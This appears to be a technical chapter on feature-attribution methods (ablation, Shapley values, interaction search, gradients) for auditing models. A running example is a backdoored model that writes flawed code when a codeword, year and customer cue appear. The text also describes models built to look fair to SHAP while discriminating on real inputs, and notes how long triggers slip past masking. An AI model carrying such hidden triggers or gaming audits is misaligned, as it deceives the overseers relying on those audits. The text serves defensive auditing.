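The table has seven rows because three features form seven groups. Each added feature roughly doubles the number of groups, since every existing group can include it or not. A prompt of 100 words has 4,950 pairs of words, 161,700 triples, about 75 million groups of five, and roughly 10^30 groups in all. When every leave-one-out score is zero, as in the example rule, those scores can't be used to choose which pair to try next.

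Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, allowed each method about 1,000 model runs per explanation. They could therefore check every group of tokens (words or pieces of words) only in short texts, typically of 10 tokens or fewer, since 10 tokens form 1,024 groups. For longer texts, they compared ways of using those runs. Trying random groups and keeping the best gave better sufficiency than LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons, which suggests that adding up the effects of individual words is a poor way to find a group that works together. Their own method, which starts from ten random groups and moves from each to a similar group whenever that improves the score, did better still.

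Dividing the prompt into larger pieces also reduces the number of groups to test. Twenty passages have only 190 pairs, so an auditor can test removing each pair and then look inside the one that changes the decision. Shapley values average over the groups instead of searching them.

### What "removed" can mean

Deletion works for a sentence in a prompt, but a missing table column needs a baseline, and so does an attention head, because later layers expect its output. The common rules are:

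| Rule | What takes the feature's place |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing, and the remaining text closes up |
| Mask token | A placeholder symbol |
| Zero | The number 0, or a list of zeros |
| Mean | The average value over a set of reference inputs |
| Resampling | The value from another input, chosen at random |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that changes the model's outputs least on average |

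Deleting a word shifts every later word to a new position and can join two fragments into nonsense. Replacing the word with a mask token keeps the positions, but a model that wasn't trained with the token may treat it as an odd word. Some replacements leave part of the feature behind. Blurring a photograph, for example, preserves large shapes such as mountains, so Covert and colleagues argue that blurring does not fully remove anything.

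Zero is the simplest replacement value for internal parts, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Suppose a head's output varies from 9 to 11 across prompts, with a mean of 10. Replacing the output with 10 removes only the variation between prompts. Replacing it with 0 also removes the constant part, which later layers may rely on for every prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes this distinction and describes zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test of what happens when heads are completely off.

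In practice the two rules sometimes agree. For the five maths heads in Llama, mean ablation gave a loss of 36% and zero ablation 41%. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the effects of both rules on grammar tests. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five model families whose average activations are close to zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, where they often are not. The choice of rule can also change which explanation method looks best. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods that did well when the experimenters swapped in activations from another input did much worse when they used zeros.

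One could also avoid picking a replacement by averaging over all of them. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, let a prompt token take every value in the model's vocabulary, weighted by how likely the model considers each value given the rest of the text. The token's score is

log [ probability of the response given the full prompt / probability of the response with that token left open ]

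This rule has the weakness shown in the example of height in centimetres and inches. If the rest of the prompt makes a word almost certain, that word gets almost all the weight in the average, so its score is close to zero however much the model uses it.

### Lost information and misleading replacements

Replacing a value can add false information as well as remove true information. For example, GPT-2 correctly continues with "John" when a prompt about Mary and John visiting a shop ends with "Mary gave the apple to". Suppose one part of the model records which name appears twice. If we overwrite its value with one from a prompt where Sue appears twice, the later layers lose the information that Mary appears twice and receive the false information that Sue does. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these effects deletion and spoofing. Spoofing can make the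 model treat the prompt as a different one, or give it a contradictory mix of information that did not occur in training.

A measure of importance should capture only the deletion. Li and Janson therefore look for the best the model could do without the component. Optimal ablation replaces the component's value with a constant a*, chosen as

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L(output with the component set to a, original output)

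where L measures how far apart two outputs are and the average runs over a set of prompts. They start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent. The component's importance is the average loss that remains at a*.

The constant used in optimal ablation carries no information about the current prompt, and neither does zero, the mean or a value from an unrelated prompt. All four rules therefore delete the same information, so if one does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from the replacement. No rule of this kind can do less damage than optimal ablation, so its result is the best available estimate of the loss from deletion alone. The estimate may still be too high, because every possible constant might do a little damage of its own.

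Li and Janson compared the rules on the attention heads and other blocks of GPT-2-small, using prompts like the one about Mary and John:

| Rule | Damage under optimal ablation, as a share of this rule's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

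For the median component, almost 90% of the damage from zero ablation came from inserting zeros rather than from removing information. The last column compares each rule with counterfactual ablation, which replaces the component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names. Li and Janson consider this the best earlier measure of lost information when such matched sentences exist, so optimal ablation's agreement with it supports optimal ablation, although counterfactual ablation can also distort a model's computation.

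The result depends on which prompts the average covers. If every prompt contained the codeword, the best constant for a component that detects it would be the value that means "codeword present". The model's outputs would not change, so the component would look useless. An auditor therefore has to include prompts without the codeword, which depends partly on luck if the auditor doesn't know what it is. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a separate optimisation for each component.

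### Inputs unlike the training data

Even the best replacement leaves the model with an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those it was trained on. If we remove most of the words from a prompt and the model becomes less confident, it may have lost something it relied on, or it may be reacting to text that no longer resembles normal writing. In the second case, the score may measure how unusual the text is instead of how much the decision depends on the removed words.

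Hase and colleagues make this objection more precise. They say that, for a finished model, the change to the features clearly caused the drop, because the experimenter changed nothing else, but that the meaning of the score is in doubt. People take the score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but how a model responds to kinds of input missing from that data depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. They imagine training BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, and then replacing the word with a mask token. Every score then compares the model's prediction for a word with its prediction for the mask token, which it was never trained to classify. Two models could therefore agree on every real word and still produce different explanations.

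To test how much the replacement matters, they trained ten copies each of BERT and its successor RoBERTa on two tasks, film-review sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from the test inputs by five different rules. Each rule removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the replacement. The two best rules were replacing the tokens with mask tokens and leaving the text intact but blocking the model from attending to the removed tokens. Replacing tokens with zeros gave accuracy up to 10 points lower than mask tokens. Averaging over plausible words from another language model produced the most natural text, but its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best rule, perhaps because a plausible wrong word misleads a model more than an obvious gap.

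Their remedy is to train on stripped inputs too. For each training example, they added a copy with the same label and 50–95% of its tokens removed. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points on intact text but rose by up to 22.9 points on stripped text, and the choice of rule almost stopped mattering. Some of the gain on stripped text may reflect practice at guessing from fragments.

The retraining also changed the explanation scores. In the sentence task, the best small groups of words that random search found had an average sufficiency of −1.5 percentage points in the ordinary BERT models, as if a few words fully accounted for the prediction, but 15.4 points in the retrained models. Hase and colleagues explain that strange inputs make it easier to find some group of words that pushes a model's confidence to 0 or 1. An explanation can therefore score well because the test inputs are strange.

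An auditor of a finished model can rarely retrain it on inputs with parts removed. Retraining changes the weights, so the auditor would be examining a different model from the one in use, and the extra training might weaken the behaviour under investigation. Retraining is also usually impossible with only API access.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a correction that requires less computation. In one of their examples, a classifier finds a tumour in a brain scan, but switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the image and leave the tumour visible. Because the classifier is biased towards one answer whenever part of the input is missing, they fit a linear correction to its output scores without changing its weights. They choose the correction that brings its predictions on ablated inputs as close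 as possible to those on intact ones. This requires the model's raw score for each answer, which some APIs do not provide. Sridhar and colleagues also warn that a model may answer unnatural test inputs differently from real ones.

Current language models also tend to drift towards one answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from pairs of sentences and asked models whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the items, up from 52% with the nouns in place. It kept only 22% of its advantage over guessing in raw accuracy, but 49% when they subtracted each answer's average score across all items, which cancels a constant preference. Much of the apparent loss therefore came from a shift towards one answer rather than from missing information.

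As a substitute for retraining, which requires access to the weights, they also tried putting five solved examples with the nouns removed into the prompt. In the two open models they tested, these examples were not consistently better than five intact ones.

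## Shapley values: how much of the output is each input's share?

Leave-one-out ablation measures a feature's effect when all the other features are present, and keep-only-one measures it when none of them are. The Shapley value averages the feature's effect over these two cases and every case in between. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for games in which players earn something together and then have to divide it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If they arrive one at a time, each arrival changes the profit by an amount that depends on who is already there. This amount is the employee's marginal contribution, and the Shapley value is its average over every order in which the employees could arrive. For a model, the features replace the employees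 and the output replaces the profit.

If v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, the score of feature i is

φ_i = the average, over all orders of the features, of v(S with i) − v(S)

where S is the set of features that come before i in the order. Many orders share the same S, so one can also write the average as a sum over sets. With d features,

φ_i = sum over all S without i of [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

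The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

In the example rule, three features can arrive in six orders. We start from the baseline prompt, which has none of them, and add them one by one:

| Order | Year cue a adds | Customer cue b adds | Codeword c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, a, c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
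| b, c, a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c, a, b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Every feature gets a nonzero score, even though the flaw remains when we remove any one of them. The main attraction of Shapley values is that redundant causes share the credit instead of cancelling each other out. The two smoke detectors get 1/2 each, whereas leave-one-out gave each of them 0 and keep-only-one gave each of them 1. Shapley values also distinguish the codeword, which works alone, from the year, which works only with the customer, whereas the degree of responsibility was 1/2 for all three.

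### Why this formula and no other

The second attraction is a proof that no other formula will do, if one accepts four conditions. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, states them as follows, apart from the name of the first, which game theorists call efficiency:

- Completeness: the scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v, whatever the other features present, scores zero.
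- Symmetry: two features that always add the same amount get the same score.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

The example rule shows how these axioms leave no room for choice. We can write the rule as

f = ab + c − abc

The last term corrects for double counting when all three features are present. By additivity, we can score the three terms separately. In the term ab, the codeword is a dummy and the year and the customer are symmetric, so those two get 1/2 each. In the term c, the codeword gets 1. In the term −abc, all three are symmetric and get −1/3 each. The year's total is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 and the codeword's is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, as in the table.

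### One formula, several value functions

The proof takes v as given. For a machine-learning model, v depends on what replaces the absent features. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless in practice, since methods that all compute "the" Shapley value give very different scores. There are three main versions. Here x is the input we want to explain, x′ is a baseline input and X is a random input from the data:

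| Version | Value function v(S) | What the absent features are |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | f(x_S, x′_rest) | Their values in one chosen baseline input |
| Marginal | average of f(x_S, X_rest) | Values from random inputs, whether or not they fit the features in S |
| Conditional | average of f(X) over inputs where X_S = x_S | Values from inputs that match x on the features in S |

The calculation for the example rule used the baseline version. The other two versions average over data, and they differ from each other when features carry overlapping information. In the simplest case, the model returns its first feature, f = x₁, and x₂ is always a copy of x₁ in the data. The features are equally likely to be both 0 or both 1, and both are 1 in the input we want to explain.

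| Features present | v, marginal version | v, conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the third row, where x₂ = 1 is known and x₁ has to be replaced. The marginal version draws x₁ without regard to x₂, while the conditional version sets x₁ to 1 because x₂ is 1. Averaging over the two orders gives 1/2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ in the marginal version, but 1/4 for each in the conditional version. Both versions satisfy all four axioms, because the axioms are about v. The model ignores x₂, but x₂ is not a dummy in the conditional version because knowing it changes v.

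Software does not always make clear which version it computes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that the scores in SHAP, the most popular tool, were defined by the conditional version, but SHAP's general-purpose algorithm estimates the marginal one.

The conditional version is also hard to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements. The model used only three of them, but the conditional version gave the other seven non-zero scores too. If none of a patient's exact measurements occurs elsewhere in the data, fixing any one of them leaves only that patient to average over. Whichever measurement comes first in the order then gets all the credit, so all ten get the same score when averaged over all orders. Adding a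 tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. One can treat similar values as matching, but the scores then depend on how similar they have to be.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the baseline version and prove that it is the only method satisfying a longer list of axioms about the model itself. One of these axioms requires that a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, not change the scores. But the user still has to choose the baseline. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues explain a linear model's prediction for a man relative to a baseline of all zeros. Gender gets a score of 0 if the data code men as 0, but a score of −10 in the equivalent model for data that code men as 1.

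The scores for the example rule also depend on this choice. Suppose we replace the all-absent baseline with random prompts in which each of the three features appears half the time, independently. The average output is then 5/8, which leaves 3/8 to share out. The codeword gets 5/24, and the year and the customer get 1/12 each. The codeword's score is therefore 2.5 times the year's, compared with four times under the all-absent baseline. An auditor looking for rare triggers will usually want a baseline of ordinary prompts. The triggers hardly ever occur in such prompts, so the scores will be close to those for the all-absent baseline.

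### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have long disagreed about whether an unused copy such as x₂ should get any credit. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that it depends on the purpose. A rejected borrower wants to know which features the bank's model uses, because changing a feature it doesn't use won't help. A biologist who uses a model to find genes that affect a disease cares little about which of several correlated genes the model happens to use.

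They ran an experiment for each purpose. For the first, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by both versions, and set the top features to their average values one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. For this kind of model the result follows from the formula, because a feature's marginal score is

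φ_i = β_i × (x_i − average of x_i)

where β_i is the feature's weight. This is exactly how much the model's score changes when we set the feature to its average. For the second purpose, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because the model had picked some genes from correlated groups and ignored the rest.

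Rozenfeld rejects this compromise and argues that only the marginal version is sound. It sets the model's input to a value and leaves the other inputs alone, so it measures the effect of an intervention. The conditional version lets a change in one feature alter its correlates, as if correlation were causation. In a linear model with two standardised features whose correlation is ρ, a feature with no weight at all gets a conditional score of

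φ₁ = (ρ/2) × β₂ × x₁

which comes entirely from the other feature's weight β₂.

An auditor's question is about the model, so the auditor should use the marginal or the baseline version rather than the conditional one. Suppose a customer's name makes the model write flawed code, and a certain city appears in company documents whenever that customer does. The conditional version would give the city part of the credit, even though removing it from the prompt would change nothing. The exception is when a developer has removed a sensitive attribute and the auditor wants to know whether the decisions still track it through other features, which conditional scores can reveal. Chen, Janizek and colleagues found that body mass index still got a substantial conditional score in a model of mortality risk that did not use it, because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. They add that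 a simple check of correlations can also find such proxies.

Like other forms of ablation, the marginal version tests the model on inputs unlike its training data, such as an age below 16 combined with a driving licence. This weakness matters more in an audit than in a bank, because a model can be built to exploit it. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic mixtures SHAP generates, so that the scores make the models look fair. Rozenfeld considers unrealistic inputs a practical problem that can be at least partly fixed. With prompts, an auditor can reduce the problem by swapping whole passages for others that fit the context, so that each test prompt still reads like a real one.

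### What a share does not say

Kumar and colleagues conclude that neither version is satisfactory. The marginal version uses unrealistic inputs, and the conditional version's scores depend on which features we list. In the copy example, x₁ gets 1/2 if we leave x₂ out of the analysis, 1/4 if we include it, and 1/6 if we include a second copy. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different numbers for the same feature.

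This also affects the baseline version. If the auditor's prompt contains the codeword twice, a change that lowered every degree of responsibility, each copy scores 5/12, and the year and the customer each drop from 1/6 to 1/12. The codeword's total share rises from 2/3 to 5/6.

They also question additivity, which the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein called "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms they discuss. Without it, one could give every feature that isn't a dummy an equal share, which would be 1/3 each in the example rule. Additivity makes sense for models that are sums. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, so one would expect its scores to be the averages of the trees' scores. But many models are not sums. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies its features, all independent and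 with an average of zero. If any feature is absent, the average output is zero, so the output changes only when the last feature is added. Every feature then gets the same share, f(x)/d, where d is the number of features, whatever its value. For the input (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and both features score 1/2. Yet raising the first feature by 1 increases the output to 1.1, while raising the second by 1 increases it to 11.

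An even simpler example has one feature with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the model

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

At x = 1 the output is 2, and the average output is 0, so the feature scores 2. The output is at its maximum there, so changing x in either direction lowers it, even though a large positive score might suggest that a higher x would raise it. The score correctly measures the difference between the output and the average, but it doesn't show the effect of a small change in x. An impossibility theorem, discussed later, extends this limit to many other scores.

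Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP scores represent but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

### Relevant features that score zero

Huang and Marques-Silva set out to check how well the SHAP software approximates exact Shapley values. The software ranked every pair of features correctly for only 113 of the 3,200 inputs they tested on small classifiers with yes-or-no features. But the exact values also troubled them, because they conflicted with sufficient sets. One would expect irrelevant features, which belong to no minimal sufficient set, to score zero, and relevant features to have nonzero scores.

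An irrelevant input can have a nonzero Shapley value, and a relevant input can have a value of zero. Both happen with a classifier that returns x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0, when all eight combinations of values are equally likely. At (1, 0, 1), x₃ is irrelevant but scores 1/8, and at (1, 1, 1), x₁ is relevant but scores 0.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, need only two features. With one choice of numbers, their model is:

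| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Setting x₁ to 1 guarantees this output whatever x₂ is, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0. It is 1 when we know only that x₁ = 1, 2 when we know only that x₂ = 1, and 1 when we know both. The scores are

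φ₁ = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 2) = 0

φ₂ = ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 1

The feature that fixes the output gets nothing, and the feature that makes no difference gets everything.

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that no axiom has failed. The model does use x₂ when x₁ is 0, so x₂ is not a dummy, and the scores are meant to explain the distance from the average output, not to identify what guarantees the output. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues warn against confusing axioms about v with statements about the model. The score for x₁ is zero because large effects cancel out. If we use each of the four inputs as a baseline in turn, x₁ scores 2 relative to (0, 0), −2 relative to (0, 1) and 0 relative to the other two, which average to zero. An auditor who looked at the scores for each baseline separately would see these effects.

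Another reply is that the example scores the wrong quantity. If the question is why the output is 1, then v should be the probability that the output is 1. Then x₁ gets 1/2 and x₂ gets 0, as one would want. This reply doesn't work for the three-feature classifier, though, because its output is already a yes-or-no decision and x₁ still scores 0 for the input (1, 1, 1).

In a follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proved that such classifiers exist for any number of features above two or three. Létoffé and colleagues then extended the result to regression models, whose outputs are ordinary quantities. These results answer the possible objections that the earlier cases are artificial because they involve very few features or treat class labels as numbers. The regression result holds even for models with perfectly smooth outputs and for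 models whose output cannot change faster than some fixed rate, a property engineers value because it limits the effect of small disturbances. These proofs don't show how common such cases are among trained models, but they do mean that an auditor cannot rule out a model's dependence on a feature just because the feature's Shapley value is zero.

### When Shapley values count counterfactuals

One way to avoid averaging over baselines that obscure the decision is to use only baselines that get a different decision. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, proved that under certain conditions the scores then have a simple meaning. Take several altered versions of the input that flip the decision. In each one, divide a credit of 1 equally among the features that differ from the original, and then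 average over the versions. A feature's score is thus a weighted count of how often it appears in counterfactuals. This count equals the Shapley value if:

- v uses the yes-or-no decision, not the underlying probability;
- the baselines are the altered inputs themselves;
- every altered input is as sparse as possible, which means that undoing any of its changes restores the original decision.

The third condition requires the changes to form a minimal edit set, which in the example rule is {a, c} or {b, c}. With the two corresponding prompts as baselines, both calculations give 1/4 to the year, 1/4 to the customer and 1/2 to the codeword. These shares differ from the earlier 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 because the all-absent baseline removes three features when removing two is enough.

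If the counterfactuals contain unnecessary changes, the count and the Shapley value differ. Albini and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires x₁ together with either x₂ or the pair x₃ and x₄, and a counterfactual that changes all four as well as an unused fifth feature. The count gives each of the five 1/5, while the Shapley values are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and, for the unused feature, 0. On three real datasets about credit and income, requiring sparse counterfactuals substantially changed the ranking of features, and in one comparison the old and new rankings were almost uncorrelated.

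### Scores for groups of features

Dividing credit among single features loses information about how they work together. Suppose a second rule has the model insert a flaw if the prompt contains the codeword and either the year or the customer. For a prompt that contains all three, the Shapley values are the same as under the example rule. But filtering out the codeword would stop the flaw only under the second rule, because under the example rule the year and the customer together are enough.

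Interaction scores distinguish the two rules by giving a separate score to each group. One version measures what a group adds beyond the contributions of its smaller groups. For a pair it is

m(a, b) = v(a and b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(nothing)

and in general

m(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

These are the coefficients we get by writing the rule as a sum of products, as in f = ab + c − abc:

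| Rule | Shapley values of a, b, c | Non-zero interaction scores |
|---|---|---|
| (a and b) or c | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | ab: 1, c: 1, abc: −1 |
| c and (a or b) | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | ac: 1, bc: 1, abc: −1 |

In the first row, the score for ab shows that the year and the customer act as a pair, and the score for c shows that the codeword acts alone. The negative score for all three reflects redundancy, because the two triggers together do no more than either one alone. The Shapley value splits each interaction score equally among the inputs in the group, then adds up each input's shares, which is why the two rules have the same Shapley values.

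The difficulty, as with ablation, is the number of groups. Methods that list every group of up to a given size become impractical at around 20 features. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, reached about 1,000 by assuming that only a few groups matter. They write the model's output as a sum with one coefficient F(T) for each group T:

v(S) = sum over all groups T of F(T) × (−1)^(number of features that S and T share)

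The assumption is that the output is sparse, meaning that nearly all the coefficients are close to zero, and of low degree, meaning that the large coefficients belong to small groups. In the experiments, most of these groups had fewer than five members. The coefficients differ from the interaction scores above, but they make it easy to calculate both those scores and the Shapley values.

SPEX finds the large coefficients without trying every group. It masks parts of the prompt in patterns that make the coefficients add up in batches. Because few coefficients are large, many batches contain only one large coefficient. To identify that coefficient's group, SPEX repeats the patterns with certain features switched between present and absent. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched features, so the sequence of sign changes identifies the group. Kang and colleagues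 choose the switches using an error-correcting code, so the method tolerates some noise in the model's outputs. The number of patterns grows with the logarithm of the number of features. With the settings they used, going from 100 features to 1,000 takes only about 50% more model runs.

SPEX was tested on film reviews and on two sets of questions about long texts. Its explanations were scored by how well they predicted the model's output when random parts of the input were masked. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score single features. It also found meaningful groups of features. In a question with 128 sentences of context, the most important group of three was exactly the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

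In one case study, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which together suggest the original puzzle. Kang and colleagues infer that the model may have overfitted to the familiar version. An auditor could test this by rewording the problem without those four words.

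With 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs, which is a lot of computation for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this by a factor of about ten by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a group matters, so do the smaller groups inside it. They checked this by removing one member at a time from the most important groups in two tasks. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the most important. ProxySPEX masks random parts of the input, trains an ensemble of small decision trees to predict the model's output from the masks, and computes the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to retain the accuracy of the full set.

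On four datasets, with inputs of 60 to 512 features, the method's explanations predicted the model's output about 15–25% better than a linear model of single features. Removing the features the method picked as most influential also changed the output over 20% more. The same method works on a model's internal parts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it found interactions among attention heads that allowed Butler and colleagues to remove more heads than they could using the linear model.

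A trigger made of two cues that must appear together fits the hierarchical assumption well, because each cue's coefficient is as large as the pair's. A behaviour that occurs when exactly one of two cues is present does not fit it, because only the pair has a large coefficient and the single cues give no indication of it.

Long triggers cause a different problem, because masking usually breaks them up. ProxySPEX keeps each feature with a probability of one half, so if each word is a feature, a ten-word trigger stays intact in only about one mask in 1,024. For a 100-word prompt, the largest budget that Butler and colleagues tried is about 5,300 masks, and about five of those would contain the whole trigger. An explanation could miss the trigger and still correctly predict the output of nearly every masked prompt. If the auditor uses whole passages as features instead, a ten-word trigger inside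 one passage stays intact in half of the masks.

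## Gradient-based attribution: how strongly does the output respond to each input?

All the definitions so far require running the model on altered prompts. Leave-one-out ablation takes one run per feature, and searching for interactions among 100 features took about 20,000. Gradients score every feature after a single run. The gradient for feature i is the partial derivative

∂f/∂x_i = change in the output per unit of change in x_i, for a very small change with everything else fixed

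A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, so software can work backwards from the output, applying the chain rule at each step. This backward pass, also used in training, gives the derivatives for all the inputs at once. In a translation example, *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the backward pass through a small Llama model took 0.027 seconds, less than half the 0.069 seconds of the ordinary forward pass. By contrast, *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that a leading method for tracing a response to passages of a long context, which alters the context many times, takes hundreds of seconds per response.

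Gradient-based attribution is fast, but its backward pass requires access to the model's weights, so an auditor who can only send prompts can't use it.

### From gradients to scores

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The gradient for one token is therefore a list of the same length, and someone has to reduce it to a single score. Liu and colleagues use its length (the square root of the sum of squares), which is proportional to the largest change in the output that a tiny nudge of fixed size to the embedding could cause. *TracLLM* (2025) describes a similar score for passages, which adds up the absolute values of the gradients of all their tokens, but warns that gradients can be very noisy. *ABLE* (2026) multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds the results. This is called gradient times input:

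score of i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

Unlike a length, this score can be negative, so it can show that a word made the output less likely. In a linear model, it is the feature's weight times its value, which is exactly how much the output would fall if the feature were zero. In a nonlinear model, it is an extrapolation that assumes the slope at the actual input stays the same all the way to zero.

To apply this to the example rule, we need a version that accepts values between 0 and 1. The earlier formula f = ab + c − abc does, and its derivatives are

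∂f/∂a = b × (1 − c)

∂f/∂b = a × (1 − c)

∂f/∂c = 1 − ab

In the auditor's prompt, where a, b and c are all 1, all three derivatives are 0, again because of redundancy. The formula is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed, so each derivative equals the whole change in output when that feature goes from absent to present. The gradients at the auditor's prompt are therefore the leave-one-out scores, and the gradients at the baseline prompt (0, 0 and 1) are the keep-only-one scores.

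### Saturation

In a real network, a gradient can be zero even when ablation would show a large effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a one-input model whose output rises with x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero because small changes to x don't affect the output, yet setting x to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. This levelling-off is called saturation.

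*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), by the same researchers, had already shown that saturation is common in practice. In one example, an image classifier was 99.4% confident that a photograph showed a reflex camera. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the classifier's confidence slightly, to 99.7%, so the pixels with the largest gradients were irrelevant. The researchers then brightened 30 images gradually from black to normal. The classifier's score levelled off before full brightness in every case, and by about 20% brightness in most cases.

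They suggest that the gradients of important features shrink only after the network has learned them well, because the input then lies far from the point where the decision would change. If so, a thoroughly trained trigger could have a smaller gradient than a weak one.

They also found saturation in a small language model. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 53%. The gradient score for "more" was −0.0009, which would mean that the word made "than" slightly less likely.

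### Integrated gradients

Their remedy was to add up the gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. If the output rises anywhere on the way, the gradients there will register it, even if the output is flat at the end. Integrated gradients, as they called the method, uses the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

score of i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i over the line from x′ to x

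The average is the integral from α = 0 to α = 1 of the derivative at the point x′ + α(x − x′). The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each step along the line, the output changes by the sum of each feature's slope times its change, and a feature's score is the total of its contributions over all the steps. In the shareholder example, "more" gets 0.66 and the four scores add up to 0.532, close to the probability of "than".

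For the example rule, the line runs from the prompt with none of the three features to the prompt with all of them. At a fraction t of the way, a, b and c all equal t:

| Position t | Slope for a, and for b: t(1 − t) | Slope for c: 1 − t² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 1 (auditor's prompt) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 2/3 |

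The year and the customer score 1/6 each and the codeword 2/3, although every gradient at the auditor's prompt is zero.

For a network, software approximates the average with a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the correct total and using more steps if they don't.

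### Why the scores equal the Shapley values

The scores 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 are also the Shapley values, and this is not a coincidence. Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 how to extend any rule for present and absent features to values in between, by treating each value as the probability that the feature is present. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the extension as

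f(p) = sum over all sets S of v(S) × the probability that exactly the features in S are present

where feature i is present with probability p_i, independently of the others. For the example rule this gives ab + c − abc. It is the only formula that matches the rule on all eight prompts and is a straight line in each feature separately.

Owen's diagonal formula then gives the Shapley value as

φ_i = integral from t = 0 to t = 1 of ∂f/∂p_i at the point (t, t, …, t)

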